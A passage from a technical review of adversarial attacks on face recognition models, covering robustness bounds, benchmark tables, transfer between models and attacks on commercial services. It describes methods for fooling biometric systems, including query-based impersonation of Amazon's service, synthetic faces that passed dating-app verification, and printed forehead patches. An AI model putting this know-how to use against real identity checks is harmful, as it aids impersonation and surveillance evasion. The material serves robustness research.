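How small a change can succeed depends on how far the pair is from the threshold and how quickly the embedding can move. Let $D(x)$ be the ordinary, unsquared distance between the embedding of $x$ and that of a fixed reference photograph, and let $d$ be the threshold. The gap is $g = |D(x)-d|$. Let $L$ be the greatest speed at which the distance can change with the image near $x$, so that

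$$|D(x') - D(x)| \le L\,\|x'-x\| .$$

To cross the threshold, the distance has to change by at least $g$. The smallest successful change therefore satisfies

$$\|x'-x\| \ge \frac{g}{L} .$$

Mathematicians call $L$ a local Lipschitz constant. Zhang and Sun explain that it equals the largest gradient in the neighbourhood of the image. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for a network with two layers, so no known method is fast in all cases. Approximating it for one image often takes minutes. Researchers therefore usually measure robustness by attacking the model.

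Training for accuracy widens the gap, but the triplet and angular-margin losses depend only on where the network places the training photographs in the embedding space. These losses don't include $L$, so a network can satisfy them perfectly even if its output changes steeply between one photograph and the next.

Two invented models show how the gap can grow while the necessary change shrinks. Both compare the same attacker with the same victim.

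| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between attacker and victim | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Threshold | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| Gap | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Greatest speed, per level of pixel change | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Smallest change that could succeed | 1.0 level | 0.5 levels |

Model B keeps strangers' scores farther from the match threshold than model A does, so it would make fewer false matches on ordinary photographs. But an attacker might need only half as large a change to fool B, because B's scores are only two and a half times as far from the threshold, and the same image change can move them five times as far. If the same change moved B's scores only as far as A's, the attacker would need a change of at least 2.5 levels.

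To tell people apart, a network's embedding has to change with some speed as the pixels change, but probably far less than real networks have. Suppose that photographs of two strangers differ by 40 levels in a typical pixel value and that their embeddings are 1.4 apart. Along the straight line between the images, the embedding has to move at an average speed of 0.035 per level. If an attack crosses a gap of 0.2 with a change of half a level, the speed near that image must be at least 0.4 per level, more than ten times as high. So accuracy and robustness don't have to conflict, but nothing in ordinary training keeps the speed down. The bound is also only a minimum, and only an attack can show how large a change a real model withstands.

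### Fifteen models under attack

Yang and colleagues attacked 15 normally trained models. Four were public versions of FaceNet, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace. Six more used CosFace's loss with different architectures, mostly small networks designed for phones. The last five, whose names end in "IR", all used the IResNet50 architecture with different losses.

The table lists the models in order of accuracy on LFW. The last two columns give the median smallest change found by C&W, the strongest of the attacks. Each change is measured as the root mean square over all pixel values, on a scale of 0 to 255.

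| Model | Parameters (millions) | LFW accuracy | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace-IR | 43.6 | 99.7% | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| ArcFace-IR | 43.6 | 99.7% | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| ResNet50 | 40.3 | 99.7% | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Softmax-IR | 43.6 | 99.6% | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| SphereFace-IR | 43.6 | 99.6% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| ArcFace | 43.8 | 99.5% | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| MobileFace | 1.2 | 99.5% | 0.71 | 0.49 |
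| ShuffleNetV1 | 1.5 | 99.5% | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| MobileNet | 3.8 | 99.4% | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.9 | 99.3% | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| AM-IR | 43.6 | 99.2% | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 1.8 | 99.2% | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| FaceNet | 27.9 | 99.2% | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| CosFace | 22.7 | 98.7% | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| SphereFace | 28.1 | 98.2% | 0.56 | 0.50 |

All 15 models are fragile. When the 20-step attack limited the largest change to any pixel value, the median change needed was 1.1 to 1.8 levels for dodging, depending on the model, and 0.8 to 1.4 for impersonation. Nobody would notice a change of one or two levels out of 255. For dodging, the change needed to fool the most robust model was 1.6 times as large as for the weakest, and for impersonation it was 1.8 times as large. These differences are small compared with the effect of training on attacked images, which raised the C&W medians to between 1.4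 and 2.5 levels but greatly reduced accuracy.

For 14 of the 15 models, impersonation took a smaller change than dodging, although Yang and colleagues describe impersonation as the harder attack. This is probably because the thresholds were set for the best accuracy on LFW. A phone or border gate would use stricter thresholds, which make impersonation harder and dodging easier.

### Did the more accurate models resist better?

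Across the 15 models in the table, more accurate models tend to resist dodging better, but the relationship is weaker for impersonation. This only partly supports Yang and colleagues' conclusion that accurate models such as ArcFace and CosFace gain no robustness from their accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and the smallest change that fools the model is 0.65 for dodging and 0.27 for impersonation, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. With 15 unrelated models and no true link between accuracy and robustness, correlations at least this strong would arise by chance about once in a hundred tries for dodging and once in three for impersonation. The 20-step attack with a limit on the largest pixel change gives similar correlations of 0.73 and 0.33.

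The more accurate models were somewhat harder to dodge, but the results don't show that accuracy was the cause. Model size is another possible explanation. Dodging the seven models with more than 40 million parameters took an average change of 0.78, compared with 0.63 for the five with fewer than 4 million, even though the two groups' average accuracies differed by only 0.2 percentage points. But size doesn't explain everything, since FaceNet, with 28 million parameters, was the easiest of all to dodge.

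Accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model resists impersonation. ArcFace and ShuffleNetV1 both score 99.5% on LFW, but an impersonator needs a change of 0.64 on ArcFace and only 0.39 on ShuffleNetV1. FaceNet resisted impersonation better than CosFace-IR despite having more than twice its error rate. The match threshold was a better predictor than accuracy, as models that accepted larger distances tended to be easier to fool, with a correlation of −0.47. Part of the difference between models could therefore disappear if they were all set to the same false match rate.

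Accuracy looks more protective when the attack is weak. Switching from C&W to the single-step attack raises the correlation between accuracy and the smallest dodging change from 0.65 to 0.80. ResNet50 then needs 2.1 times as large a change as SphereFace, up from 1.4 times. Higher accuracy seems to help more against a single gradient step than against a thorough search. The positive result for ImageNet classifiers may have the same weakness, since Rozsa and colleagues used three attacks that needed little computation and each moved the image along a single direction.

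### Architecture and loss

Yang and colleagues also conclude that architecture matters more than loss, and they recommend larger networks. Their dodging results support the conclusion about architecture. Among the eight models trained with CosFace's loss, fooling the most robust model took an image change 44% larger than fooling the least robust. Among the five IResNet50 models, which differ in loss, the gap was 21%. For impersonation, however, the gaps were almost equal, at 41% across architectures and 45% across losses.

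Softmax-IR was the hardest of all 15 models to fool with an impersonation attack, although it was trained with a plain classification loss that puts no margin between identities. It resisted these attacks better than models with the same architecture trained with the SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace losses, which do enforce a margin. This suggests that wide margins don't protect against small image changes.

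Even in these comparisons, a gap of 10% or 15% between two losses is weak evidence that one of them is more robust. AM-IR and CosFace-IR share an architecture, and Yang and colleagues note that their losses have the same formula. Yet fooling CosFace-IR took a 15% larger image change for dodging and a 12% larger one for impersonation, and it made fewer than half as many errors on LFW. Other training choices must have caused these differences.

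### Two commercial services

Yang and colleagues also attacked face comparison services from Microsoft and Tencent. They had no access to the services' model weights, so they used ArcFace, CosFace, FaceNet and SphereFace to make the altered images, then submitted them to the services. At each step, their attack masked small squares of the image around the eyes, nose and other landmarks, so that the alterations would depend less on the regions that any one model relies on.

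On Microsoft's service, 76.7% of dodging attempts and 65.0% of impersonation attempts succeeded. Dodging was the easier attack, unlike in the white-box tests. Tencent's service resisted better, though Yang and colleagues still judged it too unreliable for security uses. It was also more accurate, scoring 99.5% on LFW against Microsoft's 98.8%. Two services are too few to establish a pattern, and Microsoft's may have been easier to attack because its network more closely resembled the open models.

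### Noise, bad weather and changes of appearance

Systems also have to cope with images that nobody designed to fool them. *OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models, including the 15 above, on two altered versions of LFW. One version has 20 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur, noise and objects that cover part of the face. The other has 10 changes of appearance, such as age, expression, glasses and makeup. Each alteration comes in five strengths. The table shows the accuracy of six of the models, averaged over the strengths.

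| Model | Ordinary LFW | All corruptions | Salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | 99.83% | 95.20% | 87.13% |
| TopoFR | 99.78% | 92.49% | 70.70% |
| TransFace | 99.75% | 94.58% | 79.20% |
| ArcFace | 99.50% | 95.16% | 88.90% |
| FaceNet | 99.23% | 92.51% | 76.74% |
| SphereFace | 98.20% | 84.63% | 62.82% |

A model's accuracy on clean images is some guide to how well it handles corrupted ones, with large exceptions. Across all 19 models in Kang and colleagues' study, the correlation between the two is 0.77, and without the two least accurate models it is 0.59. But TopoFR, one of the newest and most accurate models, did no better on corrupted images than FaceNet, which makes more than three times as many errors on clean ones. Kang and colleagues call robustness to corruptions "uncorrelated" with clean accuracy in their introduction, but when they discuss the results they say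 only that the two don't correlate strongly, which is closer to the data.

For changes of appearance, the correlation is 0.98, so models rank almost the same on altered photographs as on clean ones. Kang and colleagues suggest that training sets already contain faces of many ages and expressions, often with glasses or makeup, so the network would have been trained on similar variation. The test may also be less varied than it looks. An image generator produced the eight changes of age, expression and head pose, and AdaFace scored between 96.5% and 96.8% on all of them. Such similar scores suggest that much of the loss in accuracy came from passing the photographs through the generator rather than from the specific edits.

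The corruptions caused a different failure in commercial services, which often could not find a face at all. Better embeddings can't help with these images, because the detector rejects them before an embedding is computed. Tencent's service rejected 49% of images with Gaussian noise, a fine random grain. Alibaba's service was more accurate than iFLYTEK's on clean photographs (99.7% against 98.0%) but less accurate on corrupted ones (64% against 70%), and it rejected more of the corrupted images.

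Noise is also a much weaker test than an attack, because random changes rarely point in the direction an attacker needs. If the distance changed linearly with the pixel values, random noise would typically move it about $1/\sqrt{n}$ as far as the most effective change of the same overall size, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. For a 112 by 112 colour image, that is about 1/194 as far. A model can therefore withstand visible grain and still fail when an attacker changes each pixel value by one or two levels.

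Models that are more accurate on corrupted images still tend to be somewhat harder to attack. Across the 15 models in both benchmarks, accuracy on corrupted images has a correlation of 0.72 with the smallest change needed for dodging and 0.53 with the smallest change needed for impersonation. It predicts resistance to impersonation better than accuracy on clean images does. A tester who can't attack a model directly might learn more from its accuracy on corrupted images than from its score on LFW.

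That link doesn't hold for every kind of alteration. Among nine systems Zhang and Sun tested, one was among the most robust to changes in pose but the least robust to adversarial patterns on glasses.

### Newer models and a vision transformer

Most of these models are convolutional networks, which build their output from small neighbouring patches of the image. Vision transformers such as TransFace can relate distant parts of a face from the first layers. TransFace came third of 19 on corrupted images, behind AdaFace and the much older ArcFace.

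In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) attacked seven models, including a Swin Transformer, a vision transformer that starts with small windows of the image and gradually combines them. Their attack, BoundStyle, also follows the gradient of the similarity between two embeddings, but it changes the inputs to an image generator instead of altering pixels directly. It first finds the inputs that make the generator reproduce the attacker's photograph, then adjusts them over 30 steps. The resulting face may look slightly older, be turned a little or appear in different light. BoundStyle limits how much the generator's inputs change, not how much the pixels change, so the edits can be plainly visible and their sizes aren't comparable with the pixel changes above.

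All the attacks were dodging attacks, and each model's threshold was set to give an FMR of 0.01 on LFW. The table shows the share of 156 same-person pairs from another dataset, VGG-Face, that each model still recognised.

| Model | No edit | Smallest edits | Largest edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin Transformer | 100.0% | 85.3% | 45.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 100.0% | 84.0% | 34.6% |
| RepVGG | 100.0% | 80.8% | 32.0% |
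| LightCNN | 98.7% | 84.0% | 34.0% |
| ArcFace | 98.7% | 80.8% | 34.4% |
| MagFace | 98.1% | 75.6% | 40.8% |
| MobileFace | 97.4% | 78.8% | 38.5% |

With the smallest edits, the two models that were least accurate on clean images were also the least robust. With the largest edits, they were more robust than every other model except the transformer. A difference of six percentage points is only about ten pairs, so the order on this dataset could be due to chance. But the same three models were also the most robust on 216 pairs from LFW, where all seven models had clean accuracies between 99.1% and 99.5%. The largest edits reduced recognition on LFW to 52.6% for the transformer, 52.2% for MagFace, 50.2% for MobileFace and 39.5% for ResNet-152.

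MagFace and MobileFace use the same small architecture in this test, so the result also goes against the advice to choose a larger network. That advice came from attacks with tiny pixel changes and may not apply to visible edits. The largest edits are an extreme test, because people also became much worse at confirming that the edited face showed the same person.

The transformer also did best against a second attack, DiffPrivate, which uses a different kind of image generator. Shapira and colleagues found signs that DiffPrivate adds invisible pixel noise to its visible edits. With DiffPrivate at its strongest setting, the transformer still recognised 49% of LFW pairs, while the other six models recognised 29% to 38%. The transformer's lead was smaller on VGG-Face, where it recognised every unedited pair but only 19% of edited pairs, compared with 14% to 17% for the other models.

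## Feature directions shared between models, and attacks that transfer

Whether an attack built on a surrogate model transfers to the target depends on what the two models have in common. They may arrange faces in the same way, with directions in embedding space for properties people recognise, such as sex or age. They may also react to the same fragile image patterns, which mean nothing to people, but evidence that two models share one of these traits doesn't show that they share the other.

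### Finding a direction in embedding space

A feature direction is a direction in embedding space along which a property of faces varies. The simplest way to find one is to embed two groups of photographs, for instance people with and without glasses, and subtract one group's mean $\mu_0$ from the other's, $\mu_1$:

$$v = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\|\mu_1-\mu_0\|} .$$

For an embedding $x$, the number $x \cdot v$ then measures how far the face lies in the direction of glasses.

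The difference of means picks up everything that differs between the groups. If the people with glasses are also older on average, $v$ points partly towards age. A linear classifier can reduce this problem. It looks for a vector $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive for one group and negative for the other, and $w$ serves as the direction. One standard version uses

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0) ,$$

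where $\Sigma$ describes how embeddings vary within each group. Age varies a great deal among people with glasses and among people without them, so this formula gives age less weight.

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs only one group and finds the perpendicular directions along which its members' embeddings vary most. All combinations of $k$ such directions, scaled to length one, form a lower-dimensional sphere within the full one, as the equator is a circle on a globe.

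### Are separately trained models rotations of one another?

Two networks give the same photograph completely different embeddings, because nothing in training fixes which coordinate stands for what. But the arrangement of faces could still be the same. To test this, researchers embed a set of photographs with both models, $f_A$ and $f_B$, and look for the matrix $M$ that best turns one set of embeddings into the other:

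$$\min_M \sum_x \|M f_A(x) - f_B(x)\|^2 .$$

An unrestricted $M$ can stretch and skew the space. If $M$ must be a rotation, it preserves the angle between any two faces, so a good fit means both models have nearly the same clusters and relative directions.

In *Canonical Face Embeddings*, McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2021) mapped one model's embeddings to another's for all 90 ordered pairs of ten public models. They fitted each map on 11,856 images from IJB-C and tested it on the benchmark's verification images. The models differed in architecture, loss and training set, which ranged from half a million images (CASIA-WebFace) to 17 million (Glint360K). At an FMR of 0.01, each model on its own accepted an average of 96% of genuine comparisons. When the two embeddings in a comparison came from different models, the rate was 95% with a linear map and 91% with a rotation.

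Shared training labels can't fully explain this. *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces* (2020), an earlier paper from the same group, found such maps between face models trained on entirely different people.

Many of the rotations worked almost as well when fitted on only 256 images, even though 256 embeddings span at most 256 of the 512 dimensions and leave the rotation of the rest undetermined. This may be because faces vary mainly in far fewer dimensions, as Gong and colleagues' estimates of intrinsic dimension suggest.

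In *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) repeated the test on newer models, using different people for fitting and testing. They were responding to Bhatta and colleagues, who had found that even two training runs of the same architecture give incompatible embeddings. Bhatta's group saw this as a security benefit because an operator could replace stolen embeddings by retraining the network. The table shows the share of genuine pairs accepted at an FMR of 1% after a rotation. KPRPE is a face recognition model with a vision transformer architecture.

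| Models compared | CFP | LFW | CASIA-WebFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace and AdaFace | 68.4% | 96.7% | 89.4% |
| AdaFace and KPRPE | 69.3% | 97.1% | 88.8% |
| KPRPE and MagFace | 58.0% | 96.6% | 89.0% |

Without the rotation, all these rates were around 1%, as expected by chance. The incompatibility that Bhatta and colleagues found is therefore mostly a difference in coordinates. The rates on CFP may be lower partly because Rubab and colleagues had little data for fitting the rotation, using 350 of the 500 people in the test set.

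Rubab and colleagues' search results look even better but are harder to interpret. On LFW, a rotation raised the share of ArcFace queries that found the right person among AdaFace embeddings from 0.20% to 99.62%. But their definition of the gallery seems to include the query photograph itself, embedded by the other model, and finding the same photograph is easier than finding another one of the same person.

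Operators could use these maps to keep an old gallery when they change models, and *QFacePlacement* (2026) studies maps from AdaFace to ArcFace for that purpose. The maps also make stolen embeddings more dangerous. In a US defence research programme, McNeely-White's group received embeddings from two other teams, without the images or the models. Because some embeddings carried the same identifier, the group could fit a map between the two spaces and link faces it had never seen.

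Agreement between models is incomplete. An FMR of 0.01 is a loose threshold, and McNeely-White and colleagues found that some pairs failed badly at stricter ones. One accurate model, whose training used a random 10% of the identities at each step, mapped poorly onto several weaker models, while a nearly identical model trained with all the identities mapped well. Published master faces are another exception. They failed to transfer to newer models, although a rotation between two models' features would preserve crowded regions, so a master face for one model should also work on the other.

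### Faces from an attribute subsphere

*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that relies on feature directions shared between models. It generates a synthetic face that looks nothing like the target person but that the system accepts as that person. Given a photograph of a woman, for example, it can generate a picture of a man that the system accepts as her.

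Kim and colleagues ran PCA on the embeddings of faces that share an attribute, such as being male. They then used a network to turn combinations of the main directions into pictures, nearly all of which still showed the attribute. They call the set of these combinations an attributed subsphere.

Not every attribute gave a clean subsphere. Some faces from the subsphere for children under ten looked too old, and the subsphere for hats had similar problems. Kim and colleagues suggest that a good model learns to ignore age and hats because they don't help identify anyone. If so, better training removes some feature directions, although age clearly mattered in the models that Nguyen and colleagues mapped.

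A subsphere needs surprisingly few dimensions to come close to everyone. The squared coordinates of a vector of length one add up to 1. If the vector points in a random direction in $d$ dimensions, each squared coordinate averages $1/d$, so the $k$ coordinates that lie in the subsphere add up to $k/d$ on average. This sum is the squared cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the vector and the nearest point of the subsphere:

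$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2\theta] = \frac{k}{d} .$$

With $k = 100$ and $d = 512$, the typical cosine is about 0.44, which corresponds to an angle of 64 degrees. Kim and colleagues note that many systems accept angles up to 70 degrees. So for any given woman, the male subsphere usually contains a point that such a system would accept as her. Subspheres built from real faces came even closer than the formula predicts.

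An attacker with the target model's weights can compute that point and turn it into a picture. In this white-box setting, between 80% and nearly 100% of attacks on an ArcFace model succeeded, depending on the attribute and dataset. Kim and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the system matched the picture to the target person and a separate classifier recognised the intended attribute.

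### What the queries add

Without the weights, the attacker can still find the point from similarity scores. Let the rows of $A_1$ be the target model's embeddings of 100 reference faces from the subsphere, and let $x$ be its embedding of the victim's photograph. Apart from its length, the nearest point on the subsphere is

$$A_1^{T} w, \qquad w = (A_1A_1^{T})^{-1} s, \qquad s = A_1x .$$

The vector $s$ contains the similarities between the victim's photograph and the reference faces, and $A_1A_1^{T}$ contains the similarities among the reference faces. The attacker can get both from scores that the service returns, and so can calculate the weights $w$ without seeing an embedding.

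The attacker then combines the same reference faces with the same weights in a local model. If the local embeddings are a rotation $Q$ of the target's, this gives

$$A_2^{T} w = Q A_1^{T} w ,$$

which is the corresponding point in the local embedding space. The attacker can turn it into a picture with local tools.

Kim and colleagues assume that the same weights give similar faces in different models, which is a weaker assumption than an exact rotation. They tested this with 10,000 random sets of weights, using a third model to check whether the resulting pairs of pictures matched. Almost all pairs matched when the reference faces came from a subsphere, fewer matched with randomly chosen faces, and hardly any matched with images of random pixels. If one embedding space were a rotation of the other for all images, random pixels should have worked too. The shared arrangement apparently holds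 for faces but not for images very different from them.

The main target was Amazon's commercial face comparison service. The attack compares each victim's photograph with the same 100 reference faces. The attacker fixes these queries in advance, so a defence that looks for a series of slightly altered images wouldn't detect them. The attacker must also compare the reference faces with one another once, before the attack, which takes up to 10,000 comparisons, or 4,950 without repeats.

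The table gives success rates at Amazon's default threshold, a confidence score of 0.8. Plain transfer means the attacker worked only on the local model and never queried the service.

| Victims' photographs | Face produced | Plain transfer | With queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | male | 48.0% | 91.5% |
| LFW | female | 23.8% | 86.5% |
| FairFace | male | 0.01% | 93.9% |
| FairFace | female | 0% | 91.0% |
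| CelebA-HQ | male | 23.8% | 94.2% |
| CelebA-HQ | female | 33.2% | 92.0% |

At a confidence of 0.99, which Amazon recommends for police use, the attack with queries succeeded far less often. Its highest success rate on LFW and FairFace was 13.7%. For male faces on LFW, it did no better than plain transfer (6.0% compared with 7.1%).

The attack also worked on the dating apps Bumble, Badoo and Tinder. Kim and colleagues used their own selfies to produce profile pictures of people who looked different from them, and registered these pictures on the apps. All three apps compared the pictures with a live video of the researcher and granted a verification badge.

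Plain transfer probably does worse because the synthetic face is typically about 64 degrees from the victim in the local model, and the limit is only 70 to 77 degrees. If the target model places the victim even slightly differently relative to the reference faces, the angle can exceed the limit. The queries remove most of this error by measuring the victim's position in the target model.

This explanation also fits the results on open models. Kim and colleagues used an ArcFace model as the surrogate and two other models as targets. For male faces on LFW, plain transfer succeeded 94% of the time on another ArcFace model and 82% on KPRPE. On FairFace the rates were 84% and 67%. The embedding spaces are similar enough for many attacks to transfer without any queries, and more attacks transfer when the models are alike.

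The pictures are new faces with visible attributes and no added noise, so these results support the first kind of sharing, in which models arrange faces the same way.

### Fragile image patterns

The fitted rotations describe only ordinary photographs, so they can't explain why invisible perturbations transfer. A rotation can match two models' embeddings of those photographs even if small pixel changes affect the embeddings differently in each model. If the rotation held for every possible image, including altered ones, all distances would be equal in the two models, and every attack would transfer perfectly at equal thresholds.

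A perturbation transfers if both models respond to it in roughly the same direction. Suppose the attacker changes every pixel value by $\epsilon$ according to the sign of the surrogate's gradient $g_A$. If $g_B$ is the target's gradient, the distance in the target changes by approximately

$$\epsilon \sum_i g_{B,i}\,\text{sign}(g_{A,i}) .$$

If the two gradients have the same sign for a share $p$ of the pixel values, and they agree no more often where the target's gradient is large, the perturbation has $2p-1$ times the effect of a white-box attack of the same size, so it has no effect at $p = 0.5$.

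An attack can transfer even if the models' gradients agree only a little. Dodging attacks on Yang and colleagues' models typically needed a white-box change of 1.1 to 1.8 levels. An attacker who can change pixel values by 8 levels can therefore make a change about five times as large as necessary, so the gradients need to agree on only about 59% of the values. This estimate is rough because the effect of a change isn't linear over 8 levels.

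Networks could agree this often because they learned from similar photographs. Fine textures that help identify people in one training set may also help in another, even if no human would notice them. If a perturbation transfers between two models, they share some sensitivity of this kind, but they don't necessarily share a direction for age or sex.

Kim and colleagues compared their attack with an ordinary gradient attack, and found that how well the ordinary attack transferred depended heavily on the dataset. With the larger of two perturbation limits, dodging succeeded on the surrogate model for 99.8% of photographs from both LFW and FairFace. On the second model, it succeeded for 87.6% of the LFW photographs but only 5.3% of those from FairFace.

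More than 75% of the people in LFW and in a typical public training set are white, compared with less than 25% in FairFace. Kim and colleagues conclude that models trained on few faces from a group place those faces differently from one another in feature space. A test on LFW alone would therefore overestimate how well the attack transfers in a more diverse population. An attacker using a surrogate model without querying the target would find people from well-represented groups the easiest to attack.

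### Knowing the architecture or the training data

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FACESEC*, also studied which facts about the target help most in building a surrogate. They attacked five systems: VGGFace, FaceNet and three ArcFace models with 18, 50 and 101 layers. They used four kinds of dodging attack, all simulated digitally. One adds noise of up to 8 levels to the whole image. The others put a strong pattern on glasses frames, on stickers that cover about a fifth of the image, or on a face mask.

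The systems in the main experiment were closed-set, meaning that the network assigns each photograph to one of the 100 people it trained on. The attacker knew the target's training data, its architecture, both (white-box access), or neither. The table shows success rates averaged over the five systems.

| Attack | Nothing | Training data | Architecture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole image | 76% | 79% | 91% | 98% |
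| Glasses frames | 11% | 13% | 55% | 99% |
| Stickers | 2% | 3% | 40% | 97% |
| Face mask | 28% | 36% | 68% | 100% |

Knowing the architecture helped attackers a lot, but knowing the training data barely did. The sticker attack on FaceNet succeeded 1% of the time when the attacker knew the training data and 92% of the time when the attacker knew the architecture. An attacker who knew the training data did better in only one of the 20 combinations of system and attack, the noise attack on the 50-layer ArcFace model.

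The closed-set result may exaggerate the importance of architecture. Tong and colleagues trained each closed-set network starting from the public weights of the corresponding open model. If they built the surrogates in the same way, as their description suggests, a surrogate with the target's architecture also had the target's starting weights, so the attacker knew much more than the architecture. The surrogate's training set was separate but contained the same 100 people, so not knowing the target's training data was only a small handicap.

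A second experiment gives better evidence, because it used the public models directly. Noise built on a FaceNet trained on VGGFace2 fooled a FaceNet trained on CASIA-WebFace 94% of the time. Among the ArcFace models, which share a training set but differ in depth, the rate was only around 50%. Architecture seems to matter too, although ArcFace may be a harder target than FaceNet. Face-mask attacks transferred about as often between models that shared an architecture as between models that shared a training set.

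Noise attacks also transferred much better when they were built on more surrogates. When the attacker knew the training data, noise built on a single surrogate fooled the closed-set 50-layer ArcFace 35% of the time. Noise built on four surrogates, with a method that smooths the attack's steps, succeeded 90% of the time. A perturbation that fools four networks must rely on patterns common to all of them, so this result is good evidence that the models share fragile patterns. Low transfer from one surrogate is therefore weak evidence of robustness. The same methods hardly improved the sticker attack.

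### Open-set and closed-set systems

Tong and colleagues also conclude that open-set systems are more vulnerable to attack than closed-set ones. Most real systems are open-set, since they compare people who were not in the training data. The table gives the success rates of dodging attacks by an attacker who knows nothing about the target.

| System | Noise | Glasses frames | Stickers | Face mask |
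|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace, closed-set | 40% | 23% | 5% | 26% |
| VGGFace, open-set | 26% | 79% | 56% | 67% |
| FaceNet, closed-set | 83% | 13% | 1% | 30% |
| FaceNet, open-set | 55% | 54% | 13% | 62% |

The conclusion holds for visible patterns but not for noise, which succeeded more often on the closed-set systems. Each rate comes from 100 photographs, so a difference of 10 points could be due to chance, but most of these differences are larger.

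The two tasks also have different criteria for success. In the open-set test, the attack only had to push the similarity between two photographs below a threshold set for an FMR of 0.001. In the closed-set test, it had to make one of 99 other people the network's top match. Covering part of a face may lower similarity enough to pass the first test more easily than it produces a wrong match in the second, regardless of embedding quality.

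Impersonation, generally the harder goal, transferred much less often. Glasses, stickers and masks made a closed-set system name the intended person in at most 2% of cases when the attacker didn't know its architecture. Against open-set systems, these attacks mostly had success rates below 10% when they were created using a different model.

### One pattern for many faces

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that works on many photographs. Tong and colleagues used white-box access to search for one, maximising its effect on whichever photograph in a batch it affected least. With 20 people to a batch, the same noise fooled the closed-set 101-layer ArcFace 3% of the time and the open-set version 41% of the time. Stickers fooled the closed-set version 0% of the time and the open-set version 97% of the time.

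FaceNet was an exception. Noise made for one photograph always fooled the open-set version, but noise shared by five photographs succeeded only 2% of the time. FaceNet, the less accurate model, thus resisted universal noise better than ArcFace, but universal stickers and glasses frames fooled it at least 90% of the time.

A universal pattern can also transfer between models. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, built a grey forehead patch using only the similarity scores of an ArcFace model, then tested it on two other models. They compared it with a plain grey rectangle and a piece of another person's forehead. The table shows how often each of the three stopped a model from recognising people in LFW.

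| Forehead covering | ArcFace (source) | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| Universal patch | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

The patch was more successful on the two models it wasn't built for than on the one it was. Kaznacheev and colleagues present this as strong transfer, but much of it may have little to do with transfer, because the older models are much more sensitive to having the forehead covered. Another person's forehead, not optimised against any model, already fooled FaceNet 68% of the time. The optimised patch raised the success rate by a further 18 percentage points on FaceNet, 41 on SphereFace and 75 on ArcFace.

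In a physical test, ten people wore the printed patch and walked towards a camera. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of the video frames, depending on the lighting and the database, and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. Kaznacheev and colleagues don't report results for the same people wearing a plain covering, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from the pattern and how much from hiding the forehead.

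### Do more accurate models give more transfer?

The most direct comparison of surrogates comes from attacks on a system that anonymises video by replacing each face with a synthetic one. The system uses an ArcFace model to make sure that the new face doesn't match the old. In *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026) altered the input images so that this model would misread them and the original person would remain recognisable. They created the alterations, which included noise and effects such as fog and snow, using each of seven networks in turn as the surrogate. The table shows how often the anonymised face still matched the original person at an FMR of 0.001, averaged over the attacks and over six face recognition models used to check for a match.

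| Network used to build the attack | Faces still matched |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.2% |
| FaceNet | 1.7% |
| ResNet50 trained on ImageNet objects | 1.8% |
| MagFace | 4.3% |
| AdaFace | 7.4% |
| CosFace | 8.5% |
| ElasticFace | 8.9% |
| ArcFace (the system's own model) | 20.1% |

FaceNet worked no better as a surrogate for attacking ArcFace than a network that had never been trained to recognise faces. The small effect of both may come from damage to the image rather than anything they share with ArcFace. The four angular-margin surrogates were 2.4 to 5 times as effective as FaceNet.

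Greater accuracy could explain that gap, but so could similarity to the target, since these models use losses like ArcFace's. Differences among these models point to similarity or some other design difference. ElasticFace was twice as good a surrogate as MagFace, although Friedlander and colleagues measured almost the same accuracy for the two on LFW. Rosberg and colleagues also built the attacks with Euclidean distance instead of cosine, which made almost no difference, so a mismatched distance measure doesn't explain FaceNet's weakness as a surrogate.

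The forehead patch results suggest that accuracy helps a target model resist attacks. ArcFace was more accurate than FaceNet and SphereFace and resisted all three coverings better, even though the patch was built against it. Tencent's service was also more accurate than Microsoft's and resisted Yang and colleagues' transferred perturbations better.

Other comparisons show no such benefit. In Tong and colleagues' closed-set test, noise from an attacker with no knowledge of the target fooled the three ArcFace models 81% to 87% of the time and the older VGGFace 40% of the time. The choice of surrogate models probably caused much of this difference. They attacked each system with an ensemble of the other four architectures, so the surrogates for each ArcFace target included two other ArcFace models, while those for VGGFace included no close relative.

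Kim and colleagues' two open targets were almost equally accurate, but the ArcFace target was easier to fool than KPRPE. ArcFace's threshold gave a slightly higher false match rate on LFW (0.07%, compared with a rate that rounded to zero for KPRPE), which may account for part of the difference. Croft and colleagues changed only the face detector and found that differences in image preparation can matter as much as differences between models.

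None of these experiments varies accuracy while keeping everything else the same. A cleaner test would be to train one architecture on increasing numbers of faces, then use each version as both surrogate and target at the same FMR.

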